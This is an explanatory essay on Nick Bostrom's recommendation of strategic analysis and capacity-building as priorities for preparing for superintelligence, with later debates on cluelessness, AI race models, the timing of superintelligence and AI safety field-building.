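# Nick Bostrom's "strategic light" and "good capacity" as priorities for preparing for superintelligence

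## How Bostrom chose the two priorities

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people may one day build one, and that the result could be catastrophic if they have not prepared. The last chapter, "Crunch time" (pp. 255–260 in the hardback, 314–320 in the later paperback), discusses how to prepare. Bostrom recommends strategic analysis and capacity-building above all. Strategic analysis is a search for decisive arguments that everyone has so far overlooked, and he calls what it yields "strategic light". Capacity-building means developing people, money and institutions that can change direction as understanding improves.

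Bostrom was born in Sweden and has a background in physics, computational neuroscience, logic and philosophy. According to his *Home page*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) judged that Bostrom had demolished the assumption that people can go on ignoring the future risks of AI.

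Before the last chapter, Bostrom argues that AI research may lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and rises rapidly from roughly human level to superintelligence. He also argues that this would carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. But for many of the obvious remedies, he cannot tell whether doing more would be good or bad, a problem known as sign uncertainty. The second-to-last chapter contains a clear example.

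The example is whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. It looks safer than AI built from scratch, since an emulation might keep human motives. But Bostrom points out that AI would still arrive afterwards, so humanity would have to survive two transitions instead of one. If the chances of failure are p₁ and p₂, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk. If emulation carries a 10% risk and the later move to AI another 10%, the total is 19%, and promoting emulation helps slightly. If the later move carries 12% instead, the total is 20.8%, and promoting emulation does harm. The two cases differ by only two percentage points in one risk, and nobody can estimate such risks that precisely.

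### Why some discoveries can wait

Bostrom starts with the value of intellectual work. In his account, a discovery makes information available sooner than it would otherwise have been, so its value is the value of having the information early, which may be far less than the value of the information itself. For example, proving a theorem ten years before someone else would have may be worth a great deal if people use it immediately or build on it in further work that is itself important and urgent. However hard the proof was, finding it early is worth almost nothing if the theorem sits unused for those ten years.

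Bostrom repeats a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important but didn't do it. He calls this harsh but thinks there is some truth in it, and he extends the point to academic philosophy. He argues that a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human mind, would answer the eternal questions better than today's thinkers can. People who care about the answers could therefore postpone the questions for a while and work on making sure there are competent successors to answer them.

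Bostrom qualifies this advice in his notes. He does not want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy, and he accepts that research can be worth doing because it educates or entertains the people who do it. His advice applies only at the margin, to some of the best minds. One participant disagreed completely in the session on this chapter, Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), part of a reading group that the researcher Katja Grace led on the online forum LessWrong. The participant wrote that the hardest questions in the book are about what "value" even means, and that philosophy is the discipline that lags furthest behind. This point is compatible with Bostrom's view, because he says that several philosophical problems bear on existential risk, and a question about value that somebody must settle before building a superintelligence also has a deadline.

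### The tests

Bostrom thinks a problem worth working on now must be both important and urgent, meaning that people need the solution before an intelligence explosion. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought nothing about superintelligence was urgent. In an interview that Grace quoted to her group, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might be serious in hundreds of years but that nobody could productively work on yet. One reader found this reasonable for technical research, but argued that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice, whereas the moment when technical work on AI becomes feasible might not be obvious and might come too late to do anything. Ng's point also applies less to strategic analysis and capacity-building, since people can begin both without knowing how a superintelligence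 would work.

Solving the problem must also do good. Some technical problems in AI fail this test because solving them would speed up the building of capable machines more than the development of methods for controlling them. Since sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a solution would help or harm, is so common, Bostrom prefers problems that are "robustly positive-value", meaning that their solution would help across a wide range of scenarios.

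Bostrom applies a similar standard to means, which should be acceptable from a wide range of moral views. The chapter gives no example of means that fail this standard, but the preceding chapter describes one that probably does. Some people argue that we should welcome a small or medium-sized catastrophe because it would frighten the world into taking precautions against a larger one. Bostrom doesn't endorse this argument, and he thinks there may be a moral case against all such attempts to play on other people's irrationality, partly because they make it harder for anyone to know what others really think.

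Last, the problem must be elastic, meaning that one extra unit of effort makes a relatively large difference. Encouraging more kindness in the world meets every requirement except this one, because nobody has a breakthrough idea for how to do it. World peace isn't elastic either, because many people already work on it and the obstacles are formidable, so a few more people would probably change little.

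Bostrom proposes strategic analysis and capacity-building as the two objectives that best meet all these requirements, and he defends the choice in a few sentences. He is relatively confident that more insight and more capacity are better, and he argues that a small extra investment in either can make a large difference. Both are urgent because early gains may compound. For example, an insight can redirect all the work that comes after it, and a good recruit can attract others.

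Some of these claims are more secure than others. The claim about elasticity depended on how few people had studied the subject by 2014, and it weakens as researchers and donors arrive. In his notes, Bostrom makes an exception to the claim about sign for strategic information that the world would be safer without. Compounding takes time, so it matters less the sooner the intelligence explosion comes.

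Bostrom also lists other measures as possibly cost-effective, including technical research on AI safety, the spread of "best practices" among AI researchers, and occasional chances to promote biological cognitive enhancement or reduce some other existential risk. He ranks technical safety research below his two priorities in part because some work that helps to control an AI also helps to build one, so it is less certain that the research does more good than harm.

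Brundage complained that the closing chapters were lucid but abstract, with few concrete suggestions. He wanted to know, for instance, how anyone could make scientific and engineering cultures more conscious of safety. The complaint is fair, though abstract priorities are more likely to pass Bostrom's tests. The effects of a proposal specific enough to carry out next month usually depend on how the future goes, and Bostrom had set out to avoid that dependence.

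### Robustness and expected value

In Grace's group, robustness drew sharper questions than the other tests. One reader wrote that it looked like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose odds are unclear. Standard expected-value reasoning doesn't allow for this dislike, because it means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results and picking the option with the highest total. Another reader thought robustness conflicted with ordinary consequentialism unless Bostrom meant it only as a rule of thumb for getting the most value.

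Suppose Plan A does 100 units of good with probability 0.55 and 100 units of harm otherwise, so its expected value is 55 − 45 = 10. Plan B does 8 units of good for certain, so expected-value reasoning favours A. Doubt about the 0.55 doesn't change this by itself. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.65, the average is still 0.55 and the expected value is still 10. Rejecting A merely because its odds are unclear would be ambiguity aversion.

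The reader who raised the objection also saw a possible defence, which Bostrom had not offered. People may systematically overestimate the benefits of their plans and underestimate the harms. In the example, A's expected value at probability p is 200p − 100, while B's is 8 whatever p is, so A is the worse plan if p is below 0.54. A planner who has overrated A's chances by a little more than one percentage point has therefore chosen the worse plan, and if the error is more than five points, A does harm on average. Such errors are likely because anyone who picks the most promising of many plans will tend to pick one they have overrated. The robustness test therefore makes sense as a correction for bias, and how much weight it deserves depends on how large the bias is.

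Strategic analysis can also be justified without appealing to bias. Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether A would succeed. One would then choose A in the 55% of cases where it succeeds and B in the rest, for an expected value of 55 + 3.6 = 58.6, compared with 10 without the study. Real analysis never gets so close to certainty, and it helps only if people act on what they learn. But the gap is large because A might turn out to be harmful, which was Bostrom's worry about most interventions.

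### Can anyone know the sign?

All of this assumes that people can at least roughly estimate the consequences of their acts. The philosopher James Lenman disputed that in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He argued that the effects of an act spread through history, mainly because small changes affect who meets whom and therefore who is born, and that anyone can foresee only a tiny part of these effects. Bostrom cites Lenman in a note to his fourteenth chapter and sketches an answer. He suggests that one could study the near-term effects of an act in detail and model the effects too distant to predict as a random walk, equally likely to drift either way.

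That works for some cases. Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), distinguished them from cases of complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to think the unforeseeable effects systematically favour one act, other reasons to think they favour the alternative, and no clear way to weigh the two. A random walk models these cases poorly, because the effects may well drift in a direction nobody can work out. Decisions about superintelligence look like this. For example, publicity about the danger might attract careful researchers or people eager to build superintelligence first.

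Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument furthest, in a series of posts for the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Many possible consequences of people's actions have never occurred to anyone in much detail, or at all, a problem DiGiovanni calls unawareness. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argued that nobody can therefore rank one strategy above another by its total effect on everyone's welfare.

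DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) later summarises the case in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find the first act better. Second, someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no reason to expect this of either act. Third, everyone's understanding is that coarse when the consequences span the whole cosmos.

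DiGiovanni applies his argument to capacity-building too. Building a movement around AI risk draws attention to AI, with effects that nobody can add up. Less public forms of capacity-building have the same problem on a smaller scale. A donor who saves money for later withholds it from some opportunity that exists only now, and studying one strategy can give it more weight in later decisions, whether or not it is a good one. If DiGiovanni is right, Bostrom's claim to know the sign of his two parameters fails, as do similar claims by others.

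Critics have disputed each premise. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares have both argued that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the balance is different from knowing that it is zero, and that each newly discovered consideration would upset the balance anyway. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people face the same limits in everyday decisions and are not clueless there. DiGiovanni grants that the difference is one of degree, but says that in familiar matters people understand the mechanisms much better and have less often found that they were wrong about whether an action would help or harm.

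In August 2026 the EA Forum devoted a week to the dispute, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), with a prize competition that drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won by arguing that some preferences still hold even if DiGiovanni is right about how vague the estimates are (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Suppose there are two defensible ways to estimate consequences. Act A is worth 10 on the first and −8 on the second, act B is worth −8 on the first and 10 on the second, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both. Neither act beats doing nothing on both estimates, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because the toss has an expected value of 1 on each.

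Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, came closest to Bostrom's recommendations. He proposed that the justification for preferring one act to another comes in degrees. Each act has a range of expected values, and one formula he offered divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If research has a range from −40 to 60 and the alternative is worth exactly 0, the degree is 10/50, or 0.2. If the range narrows to between −10 and 30, the degree rises to 0.5. Vinding concluded that people should back the strategies that score best, and he suggested doing research to refine the estimates and expanding flexible resources. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that anyone could define the limits of such ranges clearly enough to calculate a degree.

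The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. In the shortlisted essay *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Toby Crisford (2026) took a more pragmatic approach and defended a preference for simple, robust arguments. This preference is close to Bostrom's criterion, and it is open to DiGiovanni's standing reply that the complicated effects it leaves out may together outweigh the simple ones.

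DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every option, including doing nothing, so it gives no reason to move effort from Bostrom's priorities to other projects with the same impartial aim. But it could lead people to adopt different aims. DiGiovanni thinks that honesty, compassion and care for the people close to us can still guide action when impartial calculation cannot, and someone persuaded of that might stop working on superintelligence altogether.

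MacAskill's own advice for acting under this kind of uncertainty resembles Bostrom's. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he offers three rules of thumb: take robustly good actions, keep options open, and learn more. Learning more is a broader version of strategic analysis, and building capacity is one way to keep options open. The two differ on the first rule. Bostrom uses robustness mainly to rule out options, which leaves mostly preparation, while MacAskill expects some direct measures to qualify as well, such as support for clean-energy innovation.

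Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse in 2025, goes further in that direction. It proposes making the people with the most power over superintelligence more accountable, building AI tools for collective decision-making, and spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries. The last proposal is too specific for Brundage to have called it abstract. It is also much easier to dispute than "more insight", because keeping advanced AI within reach of many parties may intensify the kind of race between developers that Bostrom had warned about a chapter earlier.

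## Strategic analysis as a search for overlooked arguments

Bostrom mainly hopes that strategic analysis will turn up crucial considerations. He explained the idea in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism in July 2014. He described a hiker with a map and a compass who keeps making small adjustments, such as correcting the heading or pouring out some water to lighten the load. Then the hiker notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the earlier work on reading it more accurately was wasted.

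Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as an idea or argument that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, rather than merely adjust their course. For a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, it radically changes the expected value of some broad subgoal. Bostrom also thought it useful to look for "components", intriguing facts or arguments that settle nothing alone but might matter a great deal when combined with something not yet discovered.

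### A ladder of reversals

One crucial consideration may be followed by another that points the opposite way. Bostrom calls a series of such reversals about the same goal a "deliberation ladder". His main example, partly taken from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, asks whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
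2. Don't fund it, because it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and irresponsible people would make it more dangerous.
4. Don't add funding, because responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it as heavily as possible, because nobody will prepare seriously until a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower level of technology and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare.
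6. Oppose funding, because superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the risks of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not remove theirs. It is better for them to come first.
7. Don't oppose funding, because a small group will hardly affect a national budget, and it would lose the goodwill of scientists whom it could persuade to add safeguards.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the seventh step was the last. Someone who stopped at any earlier step would have had a plausible argument and a clear recommendation, but the next argument would have reversed that recommendation.

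People who want a good life seldom meet such ladders, and Bostrom suggests this is because billions of others have tried the same thing and seen the results. A utilitarian also cares about what advanced civilisations will do billions of years from now, which nobody has experienced. Bostrom adds that humanity may be approaching a turning point such as superintelligence. People may be close enough to see some of what will matter, but too far away for it to be obvious what they should do.

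### Signposts

Nobody can be sure of having reached the top of a ladder of arguments, so people need a way to choose before they get there. Bostrom compares this to chess, where a computer can't calculate every line to the end of the game. It looks some moves ahead and scores the position with a rough formula based on pieces, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. For reducing existential risk, he sketches a formula made up of wisdom, international cooperation and faster progress in protective technologies than in dangerous ones.

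He calls the quantities that might go into such a formula "signposts". A good signpost is visible from afar, meaning that people can easily tell whether an action would increase it, and they have strong reasons to think they know whether an increase is good or bad. Expected value is a poor signpost because it is hard to see which actions would raise it, even though more of it is better by definition. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to count, but it is also a poor signpost because it is hard to say whether a fuller room makes the world better.

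Bostrom offered about a dozen tentative verdicts. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because cheap computing power would probably bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of it. He wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it would have time to slow down at the end and add safety measures. He also favoured faster progress on controlling AI, more international cooperation and a larger effective altruism movement. In his slides, he gave economic growth and the prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes only a question mark each. A medium-sized catastrophe might lead people to build better safeguards, or it might cause civilisation to collapse.

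On this view, even trivial improvements might do more harm than good. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be to speed up AI slightly, in which case the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation.

Bostrom said he had no crisp answer for people who suspect they are missing something important, but he offered partial remedies. He advised them to avoid hasty action, especially if irrevocable, and to invest in more analysis. If they are unsure which moral theory is right, they can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. People whose conclusions about how to do good keep reversing can give more weight to their other aims until those conclusions settle. They can also help civilisation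 deliberate more wisely, which for Bostrom means improving how people use their powers more than adding to those powers.

He also advised people to assume that a new argument changes expected value by less than it seems to. Suppose an argument appears to turn a project worth +10 into one worth −10, but there is a 40% chance that a later argument will restore the original value. Its expected value is then 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2. The project is still a bad idea on balance, but not bad enough to justify drastic action against it.

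### What analysis is worth

A study of whether an act would help or harm can be valuable even if the study is sometimes wrong. Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.55 and −10 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without knowing which outcome will occur has an expected value of 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. Someone who always knew would act only in the good cases, for an expected value of 5.5.

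Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the act is good or bad. The probability that the act is good and the result is favourable is 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the probability that the act is bad but the result is favourable is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. Acting only on a favourable result is therefore worth 4.4 − 0.9 = 3.5. The study adds 2.5, more than half of what perfect knowledge would add.

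If the study is right with probability *q*, following it is worth 10*q* − 4.5, which is more than 1 only when *q* is above 0.55. A study that is right between 45% and 55% of the time adds nothing, because the best choice is to act whatever the result. (Below 45%, one could do the opposite of what it recommends.)

The value of analysis also depends on the starting odds. If the act had a 90% chance of being good, acting without further study would be worth 8 and acting with perfect knowledge only 9, and a study would have to be right more than 90% of the time to help at all. Strategic analysis is therefore most valuable where Bostrom recommends it, on questions where people have little idea whether an act would do good or harm.

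### When knowledge does harm

In this example, information can never do harm because a lone decision-maker is free to ignore it. It can do harm when other people also learn it and act on it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already described the risk that true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and Bostrom makes an exception for strategic information of this kind in the notes to his last chapter.

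*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen, using a model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

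In the model, teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. For each case, Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level if the others keep theirs. For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of 0 when teams know nobody's capability, 1/3 when they know only their own, and 5/12 when they know everyone's.

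With these figures, teams that know nothing have no reason to skimp on safety, because the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to compensate. When everything is public, the leader cuts precautions if it sees a rival close behind.

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves. If *e* and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know only about themselves, and 67% when they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

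A newer model supports openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, provided the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see each other's real capabilities, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

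The two models give different results about information largely because of when the players choose. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so knowledge about rivals can only change how much risk they take. In the 2026 model, firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival that speeds up. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, which favours the newer model, but its firms can only slow down, not put more effort into safety. For someone deciding whether AI companies should disclose what their unreleased systems can do, the 2013 model seemed to settle the question but now looks like an early step on a short deliberation ladder.

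### Faster or slower?

Whether a signpost is positive or negative can also depend on whose interests count. In 2014, Bostrom's best guess was that AI should arrive a little later than it otherwise would. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) returns to the question from a "person-affecting" point of view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He estimates that they could expect about 1,400 years if superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch that kills everyone with probability *P* therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, if *P* is below about 97%.

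Waiting is usually better than launching immediately if the risk is high and safety research is making progress. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The optimal wait in Bostrom's model is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. After that, people now alive lose more from another year of ageing and disease than they gain from a safer launch.

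The answer changes if the only aim is human survival. If safety progresses at the same rate and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), the best wait is about 38 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 1%. If superintelligence were due in 20 years, people who agreed on all these estimates but had different aims would disagree about whether to speed it up or slow it down.

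Bostrom sums up the possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence, then perhaps pause before fully deploying it, because safety research should go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He still likes the idea, as he did in 2014, of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, but he notes that any lead is now a few months.

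The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He also expected people to quote it as a vague argument for acceleration, although Bostrom had said it supports no particular policy. Another critic said the moral framework settled the answer in advance, because almost any gamble is worth taking if only the living count and only AI can save them from ageing. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality.

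Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a caucus in the moral parliament, and that when ethics is complicated it makes sense to examine one element at a time. He conceded that people might well misuse the paper. His reply is a reasonable defence of the method, but an overall judgment also requires considering the other moral views. Bostrom left the analysis from the point of view of existential risk for future work, which he said might never get done.

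### Strategy research after 2014

The Future of Humanity Institute called its work of this kind "macrostrategy". In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson proposed a more general account in an article for Convergence, a new organisation for strategy research on existential risk. They quoted the passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom says of many key parameters that "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", and argued that the same was true of existential risk in general.

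They divided research into levels. Values research is about what matters, and strategy research is about how best to achieve a broad goal, for example how to divide resources among different existential risks. Tactics research is about how to carry out part of the plan, such as building trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI. People who skip strategy research still act on some strategy, but one they have never examined, such as the assumption that if something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it.

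Rozendal and colleagues expected the total value of research at each level to follow an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the goals are unclear and the questions are hard to separate. It speeds up as good answers lead to new questions, then slows again once researchers have either solved the big problems or found them intractable. By then an extra researcher can do more good one level down. They therefore recommended working at the highest level still sensitive to new information, which in 2019 they took to be strategy.

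They also thought strategy research could do harm. It may waste money and talent or reveal new dangers to malicious people. It may also exaggerate how uncertain everything is, so that careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead.

Bostrom wanted to leave the eternal questions of philosophy to more capable minds, but Forethought gives two reasons in its 2025 report against leaving strategic questions to them too. Some of the hardest decisions will come before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

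People may also have very little time to think once an intelligence explosion has begun. Forethought expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, it points out, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

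Forethought also disputes the common assumption that everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It lists other "grand challenges", including new weapons, a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these, but its owner could still use it to seize power.

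### Method and feedback

Strategic analysis has no settled method and gets very little feedback. Rozendal pointed out that companies can judge their strategies by their profits, while organisations working on existential risk have nothing comparable. He and his colleagues accept that it is hard to judge the value of strategy research even after it is finished, because its consequences are difficult to trace.

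A reader in *Superintelligence 29* pointed out that crucial considerations contradict things people feel sure of, so anyone looking for them should seek out opinions that seem wrong, but many of those will be crackpot theories. In the worked example, a source no more reliable than one's starting estimate changed no decisions, so there is no need to consider every such theory. But this helps only if people know how reliable their sources are, which they mostly don't without feedback.

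Longer studies may help, because a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on more premises than a short paper can examine, and a reader who doubts just one may have no reason to change plans. A team that spends years on the question can test the premises together. But critics see the team's mistakes late, whereas with a series of short papers they can catch an error before the next paper builds on it.

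Despite these problems, some findings have changed priorities. Rozendal and colleagues give two examples, the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might each be an existential risk. In a smaller example, Bostrom wondered in a 2014 talk whether processes running inside AI systems might have moral status, and whether they might then be numerous enough to outweigh other concerns. By 2025 Forethought was recommending early work on institutions to govern the rights of digital beings.

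Such successes don't show that researchers can make many more discoveries. One commenter on the Convergence article thought that plenty of crucial considerations remained, but that researchers had already found nearly all the ones they could reliably find by this kind of work. He invited Convergence to prove him wrong within a few years. Forethought's report is only weak evidence against him, since it mostly adds new priorities and reverses few old ones.

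AI might change this. Forethought expects it to speed up research most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, and strategic analysis consists largely of reasoning. But nobody can check an argument about whether to slow down AI the way mathematicians can check a proof, so AI systems could produce new steps for every deliberation ladder much faster than people could decide which ones to believe.

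## Building a support base of people, money and institutions

Bostrom's second priority is to build a support base of people who take the future seriously, because even a decisive argument has no effect unless somebody is willing and able to act on it. These supporters can fund research and analysis immediately, then move their money and effort to a better use if the analysis reveals one.

Suppose only one of two problems, A or B, will turn out to matter, with even odds. Someone trained only for A does 10 units of good if A matters and none if B does, so the expected value is 5. A generalist who does 7 units either way is a better investment, as is any generalist more than half as effective as a specialist. But the generalist has to learn which problem matters in time, and then switch to it. Donors can redirect money quickly, but people are harder to redirect because their skills, colleagues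 and salaries tie them to their current work.

Many effective altruist organisations have moved from global poverty to AI risk in recent years, according to Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), whose *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* draws on more than 170 interviews about tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They note that some critics see this as a retreat from evidence into speculation. For Bostrom, the purpose of a support base is to make such moves when a good argument prompts them.

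### Recruiting

Bostrom wanted the first recruits to genuinely care about safety and truth, and he thought it could be worth giving up some technical progress to get them, partly because they would attract others like them.

People now usually call this work field-building. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it is still badly underrated. Her team has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team funds projects that include courses, conferences, university groups and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

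Her basic argument is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. If this takes one year of a forty-year career, it uses 2.5% of the persuader's own working time, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above roughly 2.5%. But it counts as a success only if the friend would not have joined anyway. At some point somebody also has to do direct work (research, policy or advocacy aimed at the risk itself) instead of recruiting more recruiters.

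In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, and 4% named Bostrom's.

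Bergal warns that these figures may be skewed. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents may also have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking, and their answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey also included only people who had already entered the field or come close, not those who joined a university group and then lost interest, so the figures don't measure how often such groups succeed.

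Individual stories are more informative about cause and effect, although Bergal admits to some cherry-picking. Somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later joined MATS, a programme in which newcomers do research under experienced mentors, and then founded Apollo Research to test AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He says Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS. Adam Kaufman, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some of the credit for his job to a conversation at a student retreat with its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris. Encounters like this are cheap to arrange, which supports Bostrom's claim that capacity is elastic, but they favour people who already know somebody in the field.

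Bergal concludes that many people whom safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. Shlegeris did not know how many had the ability, but he thought those who did should strongly consider it. One reader of the post suspected that good candidates stay away because field-building doesn't feel like a real career. The reader proposed that Coefficient Giving offer a kind of insurance, promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to people who tried field-building, failed and could not find another decent job. Most would find one quickly, so the promise would cost little.

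### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Some recruits end up working on capabilities, making AI more powerful. If they do enough harm, capacity-building fails Bostrom's test of sign. A commenter on Bergal's post answered this worry with invented figures. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that adds 500 people to each side lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1, because safety research grows by half and capabilities research by only a twentieth. This is reassuring only if the ratio is what matters, since the extra capabilities researchers may also bring dangerous systems sooner.

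MATS does much better than an even split between safety and capabilities work. The same reader quoted an analysis of its alumni in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on capabilities. A commenter who called MATS participants "our alumni" gave a less favorable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities, based on data about their careers over time.

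This commenter put the break-even point at about one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers, but allowed that it might be one for every ten. At eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, MATS does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. That would mean even the commenter's more cautious estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 80.

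The calculation assumes that safety research does not itself speed up capabilities. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that the work may do more harm than good if researchers make today's systems reliable enough for companies to keep going, but their methods fail on systems much smarter than people.

The break-even estimate is also for median researchers, and a few recruits have had far more influence than the median. One critic wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from capacity-building on existential risk. The critic thought that capacity-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if these companies are counted among its effects, but found it unclear whether they should be.

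Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel. Thiel was the main donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and became DeepMind's first investor.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with equally broad benefits. Its members have a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few groups people turn to for advice on what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but he also found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative.

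Bergal is more confident. She doubts that the movement sped up AI enough to deprive society of much useful preparation, and she thinks that without it people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expects recruits to speed up AI much less in future, because so many other people and so much money have entered the industry. This last point is persuasive, since one more engineer now makes little difference. Her view of the past depends on whether others would have warned about the risks anyway as AI improved after 2010, which nobody can test.

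Habryka also thinks that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough rule, he distrusts programmes that steer people towards places with incentives to build more powerful AI or gain personal power, and prefers those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. Bostrom also preferred truth-seekers, but Habryka's rule is about the incentives of the job rather than the traits of the applicant.

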